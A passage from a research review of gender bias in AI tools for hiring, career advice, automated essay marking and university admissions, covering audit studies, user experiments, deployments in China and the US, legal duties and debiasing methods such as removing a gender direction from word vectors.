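The Bocconi team's results changed in the same way. The team's plan, registered in May 2024 as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), included 45,000 CVs and a third condition that withheld the candidate's gender from the model. That December, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported in a seminar abstract that models discriminated against women overall, most strongly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. In the 2026 paper, women's overall disadvantage in scores had almost disappeared, but their disadvantage in male-dominated occupations remained. The abstract does not list the models, so newer models are only one possible reason for the change.

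#### The Mexican study

As a separate check, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated more than 14,000 CVs for *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* to represent the Mexican labour market in six categories of occupation. They had a language model score the CVs and switched only the name and stated gender. In traditionally masculine roles, the model scored women's CVs higher when they were presented as men's.

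This study's result agrees with that of the Bocconi study, which was done in a different country. It supports the finding that models penalise the gender label itself, but it isn't evidence about the stereotyped wording. This study also tested only one model, and six broad categories are too few to estimate *b* precisely.

#### Thirteen models in order of release

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gives thirteen models the same test and arranges the results by release date to see whether models' general preferences have changed over time. Each model receives 48,048 pairs of résumés for 24,024 job postings and answers yes or no to whether each candidate should be called back. The measure is the percentage of men who get a "yes" minus the percentage of women who do.

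Using the same résumés for every model removes the differences in task and occupation that make other audits hard to compare. The sample is also large enough to detect small gaps. If a model gave the man and the woman different answers in 10% of pairs, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points.

Opposite gaps can still cancel out in an average this precise. A model with a gap of −5 points in half the postings and +5 in the other half would have an average gap of zero. A trend in this measure from older to newer models would show that the average preference had changed, but not whether the occupational stereotype had weakened. Testing that would require measuring the gap separately for each occupation, or at least for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations.

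#### Averages over race

The same problem arises with race. An and colleagues' models favoured women but penalised Black men, so the average for men depends on how many of the male names suggest a Black applicant. If Black men lose 4 points and white men lose none, men lose 2 points on average when half the male names suggest a Black applicant, and 1 point when a quarter do. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* also reports significant discrimination, especially against Black men, in a simulated screening with retrieval models, which search for matching documents rather than write an answer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* accounts for the effect of race by testing gender separately within two racial groups.

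*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) adds that the evidence on hiring is mixed partly because studies tend to test only one condition and rarely confirm that their method could detect a bias. A near-zero result is much more convincing when the same test detects a difference that the researchers deliberately introduced.

### What carries over to education

Opposite biases are more likely to cancel out in overall figures for schools and universities than in those for many employers. A firm that hires only engineers will see a bias against women in engineering in its figures. But a university that admits students to engineering, nursing and many other subjects can admit men and women at equal rates overall even if a model favours men in some departments and women in others.

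An audit in education should therefore test each subject separately, using applications that differ only in gender. This needs more data than an overall average. If a model selects 30% of men, an auditor needs roughly 1,400 separate applications from each gender for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.8 points in one subject, or 28,000 in total for ten subjects. Scoring a male and a female version of each application would usually reduce the number. The Bocconi study had about 360 résumés per occupation, or 60 per model if it divided them equally, which is why its clearest findings concern groups of occupations. An auditor with limited data could likewise combine subjects, estimating *a* and *b* across all of them.

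Separating writing from screening is also useful. Many applicants can now ask a chatbot to draft a personal statement, and a university could use a model to summarise or rank the statements. Testing only the university's model would miss any difference that the chatbot introduced.

The sizes of the gaps are less likely to carry over to educational decisions. Job advertisements describe the employer's ideal candidate, and that wording may have influenced the models in the Indian study. A request to place a pupil in a mathematics class has no such description and usually includes the pupil's marks. The pay results have no direct equivalent in admission or placement, although they are relevant to students who ask a chatbot about their first salary.

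Cut-offs also differ, and they change the effect of a given score gap. Suppose boys' scores average 80, girls' scores average 2.7% less, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a school sets the pass mark for a course so that half the boys get in, 41% of the girls will. If it sets the mark for a gifted programme so that 10% of the boys get in, 6.7% of the girls will. With the higher cut-off, the gap is smaller in percentage points (3.3 rather than 8.6), but a girl's chance is 33% lower than a boy's rather than 17% lower.

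## Experiments with people who use biased systems

Audits measure what a model writes about a student, but a person usually reads the output before it affects the student. That reader may ignore a stereotype, correct it or copy it into a reference letter. People also have their own stereotypes, so an experiment needs a comparison group that works without AI. Otherwise, researchers could blame the model for stereotypes its users would have written anyway.

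### Career plans written with a biased assistant

The most direct test is *Contaminated Collaboration*, in which 123 undergraduates each wrote a career plan for an invented student. The researchers wrote four biographies that balanced achievement with warmth and cooperation, each in a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Each participant received one version, chose a career for the student and described the student's strengths, preferred way of working and likely difficulties.

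The researchers randomly assigned participants to write without AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. Both assistants were Llama 3.3 70B with different hidden instructions. The neutral assistant was told to suggest careers based only on the person's experience and skills. The biased one was told to steer men towards stereotypically male occupations and women towards stereotypically female ones, without admitting it. Participants worked in a laboratory, where they could not use other AI tools, and those with an assistant had to send it at least three messages.

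The researchers used a classifier to label each sentence in the essays as agentic or communal. An essay's agency score is the share of its sentences that are agentic. The *agency gap* is the average score of essays about men minus the average score of essays about women. The table gives the results, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Condition | Essays about men | Essays about women | Agency gap |
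|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |

Participants who wrote without AI described men in more agentic language than women. With the biased assistant, this gap was twice as large. The increase came entirely from the essays about women, which had about 1.5 fewer agentic sentences in every ten than those written without AI. Scores for essays about men did not differ significantly between the three groups.

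The contrast between the two assistants is the strongest part of this result. The gap with the biased assistant was 0.125 larger than the gap without AI, but the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.14, so the doubling could be due to chance. The fall in women's scores is significant when tested separately (*p* = 0.037). The gap with the neutral assistant was smaller than the gap without AI, but this difference is also within the margin of error, so it is too early to conclude that a neutral assistant makes students' writing less stereotyped.

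#### Which careers the students chose

The researchers also calculated a *stereotype congruence rate*, the share of essays that recommended an occupation stereotypical of the person's gender. They counted an occupation as stereotypically female if women hold more than 60% of its jobs in the US, and as stereotypically male if men do. Essays that recommended a more balanced occupation did not count as congruent. The rate was 71% with the biased assistant, significantly higher than the 45% without AI and the 39% with the neutral assistant.

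This rate is above zero even without stereotyping. If every participant recommended software development and half the biographies were about men, it would be 50%. Similarly, participants using the neutral assistant chose male-dominated occupations in 62% of essays about men and 60% of essays about women. The biased assistant mainly changed the careers chosen for women. Participants using it recommended a female-dominated occupation in 70% of essays about women, compared with 15% for those using the neutral assistant.

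Participants did not accept everything the assistant suggested. When the biased model wrote essays alone, it chose a female-dominated occupation for 93.5% of the women. But none of the 42 participants who used it reported noticing anything unusual, and they rated its influence on their recommendations slightly lower than users of the neutral assistant did. Each participant saw only one biography, so nobody could compare the advice for a man with the advice for a woman whose biography was otherwise identical.

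#### How far the result extends

The researchers used an instruction to create a very strong bias. When the models wrote alone, the agency gap was 0.343 for the biased version and 0.019 for the neutral one. The experiment shows that a strong bias can pass into students' writing, but it does not show how much of the weaker bias in unprompted advice would pass through, because no group used a chatbot with its ordinary settings.

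All participants came from one course at one university, and 89 of the 123 were men. The gap with the biased assistant was 0.264 among male writers alone, so the result does not depend on the mix of participants, but there were too few women to tell whether they respond differently. Participants also wrote about a stranger, for bonus marks, whereas a student planning her own career knows what she enjoys and has more reason to reject a poor suggestion.

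### An assistant with no measurable bias

Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, found no such transfer. In their experiment, 231 students wrote reviews of business models in German. Forty had no help, 139 received suggestions for their next sentence from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and 52 in a university class got general advice from an older kind of system, such as to write shorter sentences. The researchers measured gender bias in the reviews by counting which words appeared near male and female terms, and by using the WEAT and a version of it for whole sentences. Gender bias did not differ significantly between reviews written with and without the models' suggestions.

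The suggestions showed no measurable bias either, so the students had no bias to copy. GPT-2's word vectors contained significant gender associations, but these did not appear in the sentences it suggested. One possible reason is that the researchers had trained GPT-2 further on a large collection of student reviews, which earlier work had found to be unbiased. Another is that a review of a business model rarely mentions anyone's gender, whereas a career plan requires the writer to choose an occupation for a particular man or woman.

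Wambsganss and colleagues are optimistic about AI writing support in the classroom. Their results support this optimism for tasks like theirs, but not for tasks in which students or teachers write about people.

### Suggestions that go against the stereotype

If a biased assistant can make writing more stereotyped, one that contradicts stereotypes might make it less so. Baumler and Daumé (2024) tested this in *When Stereotypes GTG* with 414 people recruited online, who wrote short stories on their phones. Seventy-four wrote unaided, and 340 saw up to three next-word suggestions from a language model, as on an ordinary phone keyboard. The researchers instructed the model to follow a stereotype in some stories and contradict it in others, for example by suggesting "he" for a doctor in the first case and "she" in the second.

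The table shows women's share of the characters whose gender was clear, calculated from the ratios in the study.

| Character | No suggestions | Model suggested a man | Model suggested a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| Detective | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| Doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |

The model's suggestions of female characters had a large effect, but women never became the majority of the characters, even when the model always suggested a woman. For the detective, writers were significantly less likely to accept a word that made the character a woman than one that made the character a man.

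Whether 42% is too low depends on the standard. It is below an even split but well above the 26.3% of US detectives who were women in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a model would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time for women to make up 26.3% of the detectives in the finished stories. If a developer matched the suggestions to the workforce, so that the model suggested a woman 26.3% of the time, the expected share in the stories would be only 17.7%.

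Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference compared with no suggestions, which seems to conflict with the experiment on career plans. One explanation is that unaided writers already made 94% of presidents men, so the model could hardly increase the stereotype. In the career plan experiment, users of the neutral assistant gave most women male-dominated occupations, which left plenty of room for change. A single suggested word also gives a writer much less to adopt than a conversation that explains why someone should become a nurse. With only 74 people writing unaided, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

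The experiment used stories about invented characters, so its percentages do not apply to advice or recommendation letters. It does show that removing bias from a model's suggestions may not remove it from the finished text. For example, a teacher who edits an unbiased draft of a recommendation letter could put the stereotype back in.

### Would students accept less stereotyped recommendations?

Students may also prefer stereotyped advice. *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a recommender system, a program that uses the choices of people with similar interests to predict what someone will choose. Like a language model, it represents people as vectors. The researchers trained it on the Facebook likes and university majors of 16,619 people.

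They made two versions. The biased one recommended majors to women based on other women's majors, and to men based on other men's. The debiased one used everyone's majors and removed each user's position on an axis running from the average man to the average woman. For example, if that axis is (1, 0), a user at (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0, 0.8). Among its most frequent recommendations, the biased version suggested computer science only to men, while the debiased version suggested it to men and women at similar rates (4.8% and 4.1%).

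Each of 202 students at a US university received three recommendations from either the biased or the debiased version of a recommendation system and said whether they would consider them. A "yes" scored 1, "I don't know" 0.5 and "no" 0. The average score was 0.372 for the biased version and 0.279 for the debiased one, a significant difference.

Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to students' own biases. Students' acceptance averaged 0.23 for fields they thought the other gender dominated and 0.36 for fields they thought their own gender dominated. Almost all of this difference came from men, whose acceptance was 0.145 for fields they saw as female-dominated and 0.467 for those they saw as male-dominated. Women accepted both kinds about equally often.

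However, this aversion can explain only a small part of the preference for the biased version. Fields that students associated with the other gender made up 25% of the debiased version's recommendations and 15% of the biased version's. If acceptance is about 0.13 lower for such fields, the extra 10 percentage points would lower the debiased version's average acceptance by 0.013, but the actual difference between the versions was 0.093.

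Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025) point out in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* that the debiased version also left out a term that favours popular majors. Students may have disliked being offered obscure subjects, which could explain more of the result.

#### A closer comparison

Krause and colleagues repeated the experiment with two versions of a model that differed only in whether they used gender-related preferences. They analysed answers from 762 German speakers, who chose between adult education courses and then rated the system's recommendations. Participants again rated the biased recommendations higher on average, but this preference was significant only among women. Men slightly preferred the debiased recommendations, though their preference could be due to chance.

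The US result would suggest otherwise, because there men were the ones who avoided fields associated with the other gender. But the two studies asked about very different choices, and a man who would not consider a nursing career might still take a yoga class. Women also made up 74% of the people whose choices trained the German system, so it may have learned women's preferences better and lost more useful information about them when the researchers removed gender. Krause and colleagues could not tell whether gender or being in the majority caused the difference.

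In a follow-up survey by Wang and colleagues, 20 students rated an explanation of bias and fairness as the most promising way to get them to accept debiased recommendations. In the German study, however, half the participants read a short explanation of gender bias, which said that the system had removed stereotypes. The explanation had no significant effect on their ratings, although a longer or clearer one might have worked better.

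#### What this means for a fairer system

A company that judges its system by user satisfaction could have a reason to keep the bias. But average acceptance is a poor measure of whether advice widens students' choices. Suppose a biased system recommends engineering to none of 100 women, while a fairer one recommends it to 20, of whom five would consider it. The 15 refusals may lower the fairer system's average score, but five women gain an option. The US study gives some reason to expect this benefit, because women in it were about as willing to consider fields they saw as male-dominated as ones they saw as female-dominated.

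The benefit also depends on students continuing to use the system. In the US study, students rated their willingness to use the system again at 3.20 out of 5 for the debiased version and 3.47 for the biased one, although the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Teachers' stereotypes and girls' choice of school

People who say they would consider a major may not enroll in it. The best evidence here that an adviser's stereotype can affect a real educational choice comes from a study of teachers. *Implicit Stereotypes* (Carlana, 2019) used an Implicit Association Test to measure how about 1,400 mathematics and literature teachers in northern Italy associated gender with science and the humanities, then linked the results to their pupils' test scores and choice of high school.

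Pupils' family background and other characteristics were not systematically related to their teachers' stereotypes, so the assignment of pupils to teachers was close to random. This matters because parents with traditional views might otherwise have chosen teachers who shared them. Carlana also compared girls and boys in the same class, which rules out anything that affects both equally, such as a generally poor teacher.

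Boys outscored girls in mathematics by 0.15 standard deviations in classes whose teacher associated mathematics with girls, and by 0.20 in classes whose teacher associated it with boys. The wider gap came from lower scores among girls, especially those who had started with low marks, while boys' scores did not change. Girls whose mathematics teachers held stronger stereotypes were also less confident in their mathematical ability.

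These girls were also more likely to enter vocational schools, following their teachers' recommendations. Italian pupils may ignore the recommendation, but the choice has lasting consequences. Only 1.7% of pupils who finished the vocational track in 2016 went to university, compared with 73.7% from the academic track. But the effect on school choice came from pupils with low or missing test scores. Among pupils with complete scores, it was smaller and indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that stereotypes lowered girls' mathematics results is therefore stronger than the evidence that they changed girls' choice of school.

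#### Would a chatbot have a similar effect?

A chatbot probably has a much weaker influence than a teacher. Italian pupils spend at least six hours a week with their mathematics teacher, usually for three years, and the school sends its recommendation home in an official letter. A teacher can also discourage a girl through everyday teaching, long before recommending a school. A student may have only a few conversations with a chatbot, and can close the window or ask another model.

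A chatbot can reach far more students than a teacher can, and its bias may be harder to escape. A girl with a stereotyped mathematics teacher may have a science teacher who encourages her, but students across a country may all consult the same few models. Students might also trust a computer to be impartial, and even distrust may not protect them. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes a hiring experiment in which even people who thought poorly of a racially biased AI system shifted their choices towards its preferences.

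Both arguments are speculative, since Carlana studied only teachers. The outcomes in the AI experiments were essays, stories and ratings, and no experiment followed students until they enrolled on a course. Portell-Fonolla and colleagues also found few long-term studies in their review. Krause and colleagues call for field studies because people may choose differently when they have to spend time and money on a decision.

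A field study could randomly give students either an ordinary chatbot or a version corrected for gender bias, then compare their university applications. The study would have to be large. If 10% of girls normally applied for engineering and the corrected version raised this to 12%, researchers would need about 3,800 girls in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if they assigned each school to a single version, because students at the same school tend to make similar choices.

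## Observations of systems in use

Observing a system in use can show how it has affected students by gender if someone records the results separately for girls and boys. Texas has published results by gender for its school tests. Accounts of admissions tools in American universities and of AI application advisers in China describe how the systems work and how many people use them, but give no results by gender. None of these sources documents a student who lost a mark or a place because of a gendered association, so the risk is still inferred from audits, which show what a system could do.

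### Choosing a degree with AI in China

AI advice on degrees is already routine in China. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 gaokao, the national college entrance exam. It also cites media reports that more than 10 million people used Baidu's application assistant on a single day in June 2025, after exam scores came out. Candidates enter their score, provincial rank, subjects and preferences into such assistants, which then recommend universities and majors.

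*AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) reports findings from the market research firm iiMedia. The firm found that 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draw up an application plan, and that more than 60% of parents treated AI recommendations as a key reference. It also expected over 92 million users in 2026, about seven times the number of candidates, so this figure must include many parents and other users. The 78.4% figure is more useful here and would mean about 10 million candidates, but Zhang does not explain how iiMedia collected its data.

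These figures measure how many people see the advice, not how many follow it. One mother told Zhang that she found AI useful but would also listen to teachers and her child. Another parent thought AI was too inaccurate for such an important decision.

The Ministry of Education runs its own free service, Sunshine Application, which opened in June 2024. According to China Education Daily (2026), the service's AI assistant suggests options based on a candidate's province, exam subjects and scores. Candidates can also filter courses by past admission results, student satisfaction and graduates' destinations, and take 21 career tests.

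The newspaper does not list gender among the inputs, but the service could still give girls and boys different advice. A candidate's choice of exam subjects can act as a proxy for gender, and records of graduates' careers reflect a workforce in which men and women do different jobs.

Inner Mongolia News (2026) reports that users must verify their identity, and Chinese identity numbers contain a digit that indicates sex. If the ministry linked these records, it could compare the majors that the service suggests to girls and boys with the same scores and subjects. It could also check whether candidates followed the suggestions by looking at their formal applications, which they submit separately through their province's official system.

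### Automated marking in Texas

Texas used an automated scoring engine on 9.7 million written answers in its spring 2024 reading and language arts tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The engine alone set the mark for about 72% of them. It is trained to reproduce human marks, using answers to the same question that people have already marked. People mark a random sample of about 10% of the answers, as well as answers that look unusual or that the engine marks with low confidence, and their marks are final.

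The random sample makes it possible to compare human and automated marks for the same answers. It contained about 454,000 answers by girls and 463,000 by boys. The table shows differences in standard deviations, and a positive difference means that the engine gave higher marks than people did.

| Type of answer | Same mark, girls | Same mark, boys | Difference, girls | Difference, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
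| One-point question | 95.8% | 95.6% | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Two-point question | 78.5% | 78.6% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Essay, use of language | 56.3% | 59.5% | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Essay, ideas | 52.0% | 55.7% | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The engine treated girls and boys almost identically by this measure. The largest gap, on two-point questions, favoured girls by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.02 of a point. On one of the eight two-point questions, the engine's agreement with human markers on boys' answers fell below the agency's target.

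The engine's essay marks matched the human markers' less often for girls than for boys. Its average marks were close to the human averages for both, so the lower agreement does not mean that it undermarked girls. Agreement may have been higher for boys because more of them wrote very weak essays, which are easy to agree on. Agreement was also higher for students still learning English than for white students.

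The Texas comparison, like the controlled essay-scoring studies, cannot detect a bias that the human markers share. It also covers only one subject area. The agency reports on science and social studies separately, and comparing the gaps across subjects would show whether the engine favours boys in science and girls in reading.

Texas also tested the engine before using it to determine students' marks. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from the regional education service centre ESC Region 13, explains that the state first had the engine re-mark answers from spring 2023, after students had received their human marks. The trial checked results for male and female students.

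### Application essays at American universities

Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that universities across the United States, including the California Institute of Technology, use AI to help read essays and review transcripts. Fortune (2025) reports that colleges use AI mainly for transcripts and data entry, and that they insist it does not make admission decisions.

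Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. Two people used to score each application essay on a 12-point scale. Under the new system, one person and one AI reader score it, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points (Virginia Tech, *FAQs*, 2025). The university says the AI's role is to confirm the human score.

If the human score stands whenever it is close to the AI's score, the AI can affect an applicant only by triggering another human reading. A gender bias in the AI would then do less harm than in a system that sets the mark itself. It could also be detectable, because the share of essays sent to a second human reader might differ between girls and boys.

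Virginia Tech states that its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but the FAQs give no results by gender. Juan Espinoza, the official in charge of enrolment, said in COWC's *College Admissions News*, a college-counselling newsletter, that three language models vote on each score. He said this method produced the least bias of those the university tried, but did not specify what kind of bias.

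A vote among three models helps when their mistakes are unrelated. If each model independently misjudges 20% of essays, a majority will misjudge only 10.4%. But if all three have learned the same association between gender and ability, the vote will preserve it. Consistency, which Espinoza praised in Fortune's report, does not help either, because a consistent bias affects every applicant in the group.

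The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has used automated essay scoring since 2019, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The system learned from scores given by the admissions office's strongest evaluators, and rates grammar and writing quality from 1 to 4. Evaluators consider this score alongside the rest of the application and can override it. The university does not use the score to eliminate applicants in a first round.

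UNC removes identifying information before it sends essays to the company that scores them. This should hide the applicant's name, but an essay about captaining a girls' football team still reveals gender. The student newspaper's article gives no results by gender, so it is unclear whether such details affect the score.

ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges* reports that North Carolina State University uses AI to summarise applications and transcripts. A person then reads the essay and reviews the whole application, which should limit the harm if a summary leaves out something important.

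### Systems that learn from past decisions

The best-known gender-biased selection tool was built for recruitment. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental program to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained the program on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. The program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected how the program treated those terms, but could not rule out that it would use other proxies for gender, and eventually abandoned the project.

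Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone. The case is good evidence of a biased system, but it does not identify any candidate who was denied a job because of it.

A chatbot picks up broad stereotypes from general text. A system trained on an organisation's own records, as Amazon's program was, can also pick up local patterns, such as how often that organisation hired graduates of a particular college. Its bias is easier to trace because the organisation can examine those records, whereas a university that buys access to a chatbot usually cannot inspect the chatbot's training text.

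The essay scorers at UNC and in Texas resemble Amazon's program in this respect, because they learned from human scores. But their task is much narrower. A system that copies a marker's judgment of grammar has less opportunity to reproduce old hiring patterns than one that predicts who will make a good engineer.

According to a University of Warwick web page, researchers trained models to predict admission using applications to the School of Science at a large urban research university. The predictions showed significant bias by gender, race and whether applicants were the first in their family to attend university. The page does not give the size or direction of the gender bias, or indicate that the university used the models to select students.

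### Real requests to ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, tested how users' names affect ChatGPT's answers to real requests. It analysed 1.1 million English requests that paying subscribers sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. The six models tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, are all now old.

ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time of the study it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. Researchers took the first message of each conversation and generated new answers to it, as if the user had a typically female or typically male name. GPT-4o then compared the answers without being shown which name was used for each. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

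One request used the abbreviation "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT suggests education projects to 60% of women and 40% of men, and engineering projects to the rest. If we randomly pair a woman's answer with a man's, the woman gets education and the man engineering in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, and the opposite happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The researchers subtract the second from the first, which gives a net rate of 20%, the same as the gap between 60% and 40%. If the name made no difference, the net rate would be zero.

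In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of GPT-4o mini's answers did not differ significantly between genders. Bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

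People rated 50 pairs of answers to check GPT-4o's judgement, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by a different company, agreed with people about equally well, so the result probably does not depend on using an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI models.

#### What the low rate leaves out

The 0.1% figure covers all kinds of requests, including many for which gender is irrelevant, such as a division problem. If 1% of chats concerned careers and all the harmful stereotypes occurred there, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% in those chats. The rates for particular tasks are more informative, but the researchers measured them with the name in a profile that users can write for ChatGPT. When GPT-4o mini got the name from its memory of earlier chats instead, its rates were about twice as high.

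Eloundou and colleagues also filtered out the small share of requests that implied the user's gender. The results would exclude a student who writes "I'm a girl who likes physics", although the career audits suggest that such explicit cues can matter. Changing the name also cannot reveal unequal treatment of differences in how men and women write.

The study is part audit and part observation, because the requests were real but the researchers generated the answers afterwards. It shows how often a name changed an answer, but not whether any user chose differently as a result. Eloundou and colleagues mention a later large-scale analysis of how people use Anthropic's Claude, but it did not focus on bias.

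### Legal duties that could produce evidence

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if schools or universities use them to decide admission, assess learning or determine what level of education a student can enter. The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027. Developers will have to examine their data for possible bias, document how well the system performs and design it to keep logs. Schools and universities will have to monitor the system, retain the logs they control and tell students that the system is in use. Public institutions will also have to assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before they start using the system.

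These duties should give regulators much better records, but they do not require a university to publish its results by gender. The duties also depend on a system's intended purpose, so a general chatbot that a student uses at home will probably fall outside the education category.

Title IX, a 1972 US law, prohibits sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money, with no exception for decisions made with software. It does not cover undergraduate admissions at private universities, so it applies to admissions at Virginia Tech and UNC but not to undergraduate admissions at Caltech. Long-standing regulations under Title IX also prohibit sex discrimination in counselling. If a class is overwhelmingly male or female, the school must make sure that biased counselling or tests are not the reason.

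A tool that rejects Emily and accepts an otherwise identical Jack treats them differently because of sex, which is the clearest kind of violation. A tool that rewards membership in a mostly male robotics club is harder to challenge because it applies the same rule to everyone. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against this second kind of discrimination, known as disparate impact. Title IX also does not require schools to report an automated tool's error rates by gender, so a student may have no way to learn that she has grounds for a complaint.

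### What records of real use could show

Records of real use show what students write and what teachers or admissions officers do with the answers, both of which an auditor has to guess. Researchers can also use these records to track which course students enter and whether they pass it. The records can reveal benefits as well as harms. In a US field experiment with 1,295 job applicants and 187 evaluators, reviewed by Portell-Fonolla and colleagues, openness about the use of AI increased application rates and reduced bias.

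However, a difference between girls and boys in such records does not show that the system caused it. Girls may have applied for different courses or had different marks. A university could audit its system with real applications, as OpenAI did with real requests, to measure how much of the gap in its records depends on gender cues.

Without records by gender, outsiders may be unable to tell a fair system from a biased one, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence of fairness. With such records, universities with many applicants could detect quite small gaps. Suppose half of Virginia Tech's 57,622 applications came from women and 20% of essays went to a second human reader. The university would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one percentage point between the shares of women's and men's essays sent to a second reader.

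## Trials of methods for reducing the bias

*Debiasing* means changing a model's training text, its internal numbers, the prompt or the procedure in which the model is used to weaken an unwanted association or its effect. Researchers have tested most of these methods on word lists, short biographies or hiring prompts, and have tested very few on decisions about students.

### Changing the training text

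The retraining experiments with Pythia and OLMo 2 replaced pronouns in one direction. The more common method, *counterfactual data augmentation*, keeps every sentence and adds a copy with the gendered words swapped. In the nurse and chart example, writers used "she" 87 times in 100 and "he" 13 times. Adding the swapped copies gives 100 of each, so the model's average penalty is smallest when it gives both words a probability of 0.5.

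Swapping changes only the words on the researcher's list. Names need a separate list, and in Italian the program would also have to change adjective endings. Swapping makes some copies false, as with the "Seagoing Cowgirls" in the feedback experiment. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* reports that a naive use of the method fails to meet fairness requirements for individual cases when the model is in use.

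Developers can instead balance the number of men and women in the examples from which a model learns a task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies from *Bias in Bios*, but gave it only male professors and female nurses. When they tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, its accuracy was 61.9% overall and 24.4% for the group it classified least accurately. A classifier trained on balanced biographies had an accuracy of 93.0% overall and 91.9% for its least accurate group.

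Steed and colleagues, by contrast, found that balancing hardly changed the gaps in RoBERTa's predictions. Their task had 28 occupations, some of which are hard to tell apart, and men and women in the same occupation wrote different things about their work. Professors and nurses are easy to tell apart once gender no longer predicts occupation. Balancing also needs enough examples from the minority gender. If 150 of the 1,000 surgeons in a collection are women, a balanced sample without repeats can contain only 300 surgeons.

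### Removing a gender direction from word vectors

Changing the finished vectors is much cheaper than retraining. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and calculated the direction *g* that best accounts for the differences within the pairs. They then removed this direction from the vector *v* of every word that should be neutral:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *g*)*g*

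In the earlier two-number example, "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96) and *g* is (1, 0). The dot product *v* · *g* is 0.28, so the new vector is (0, 0.96), or (0, 1) after scaling it back to length 1. The cosine of "nurse" with "she" falls from 0.94 to 0.80, and its cosine with "he" rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

Words such as "mother" should keep their gender, so the method needs a list of exceptions. The researchers chose 218 words with the help of dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases. A further step, *equalising*, places both words of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" at the same distance from every neutral word. A small drawback is that this removes some real differences in meaning, since only "grandfather" is also a verb for exempting something from a new rule.

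After this treatment, the share of the top 150 analogies that most raters judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the treated ones with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word meaning changed by at most 0.4 points out of 100.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, objected that any mistake in the list of exceptions carries over into the vectors. They also wanted to keep information about gender for uses such as medicine and social science. Their version of GloVe therefore reserves one number in each vector for gender. During training, it minimises the sum of three penalties:

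- GloVe's usual penalty for predicting badly how often words occur together
- a penalty that pushes words such as "waiter" and "waitress" apart in the reserved number
- for each neutral word, the square of the dot product between its other numbers and the gender direction

A user can then keep or drop the reserved number. The researchers compared the vectors on WinoBias, using a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The scores combine missed and wrong links, and 100 is perfect.

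| Vectors | Sentences that fit the stereotype | Sentences that contradict it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| GloVe after Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| Gender-neutral GloVe, reserved number dropped | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

Both methods roughly halved the gap and slightly raised the average over the two kinds of sentence. The new training procedure lowered scores on word analogies by about two points but improved most scores for word similarity.

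### Why "debiased" words still cluster by gender

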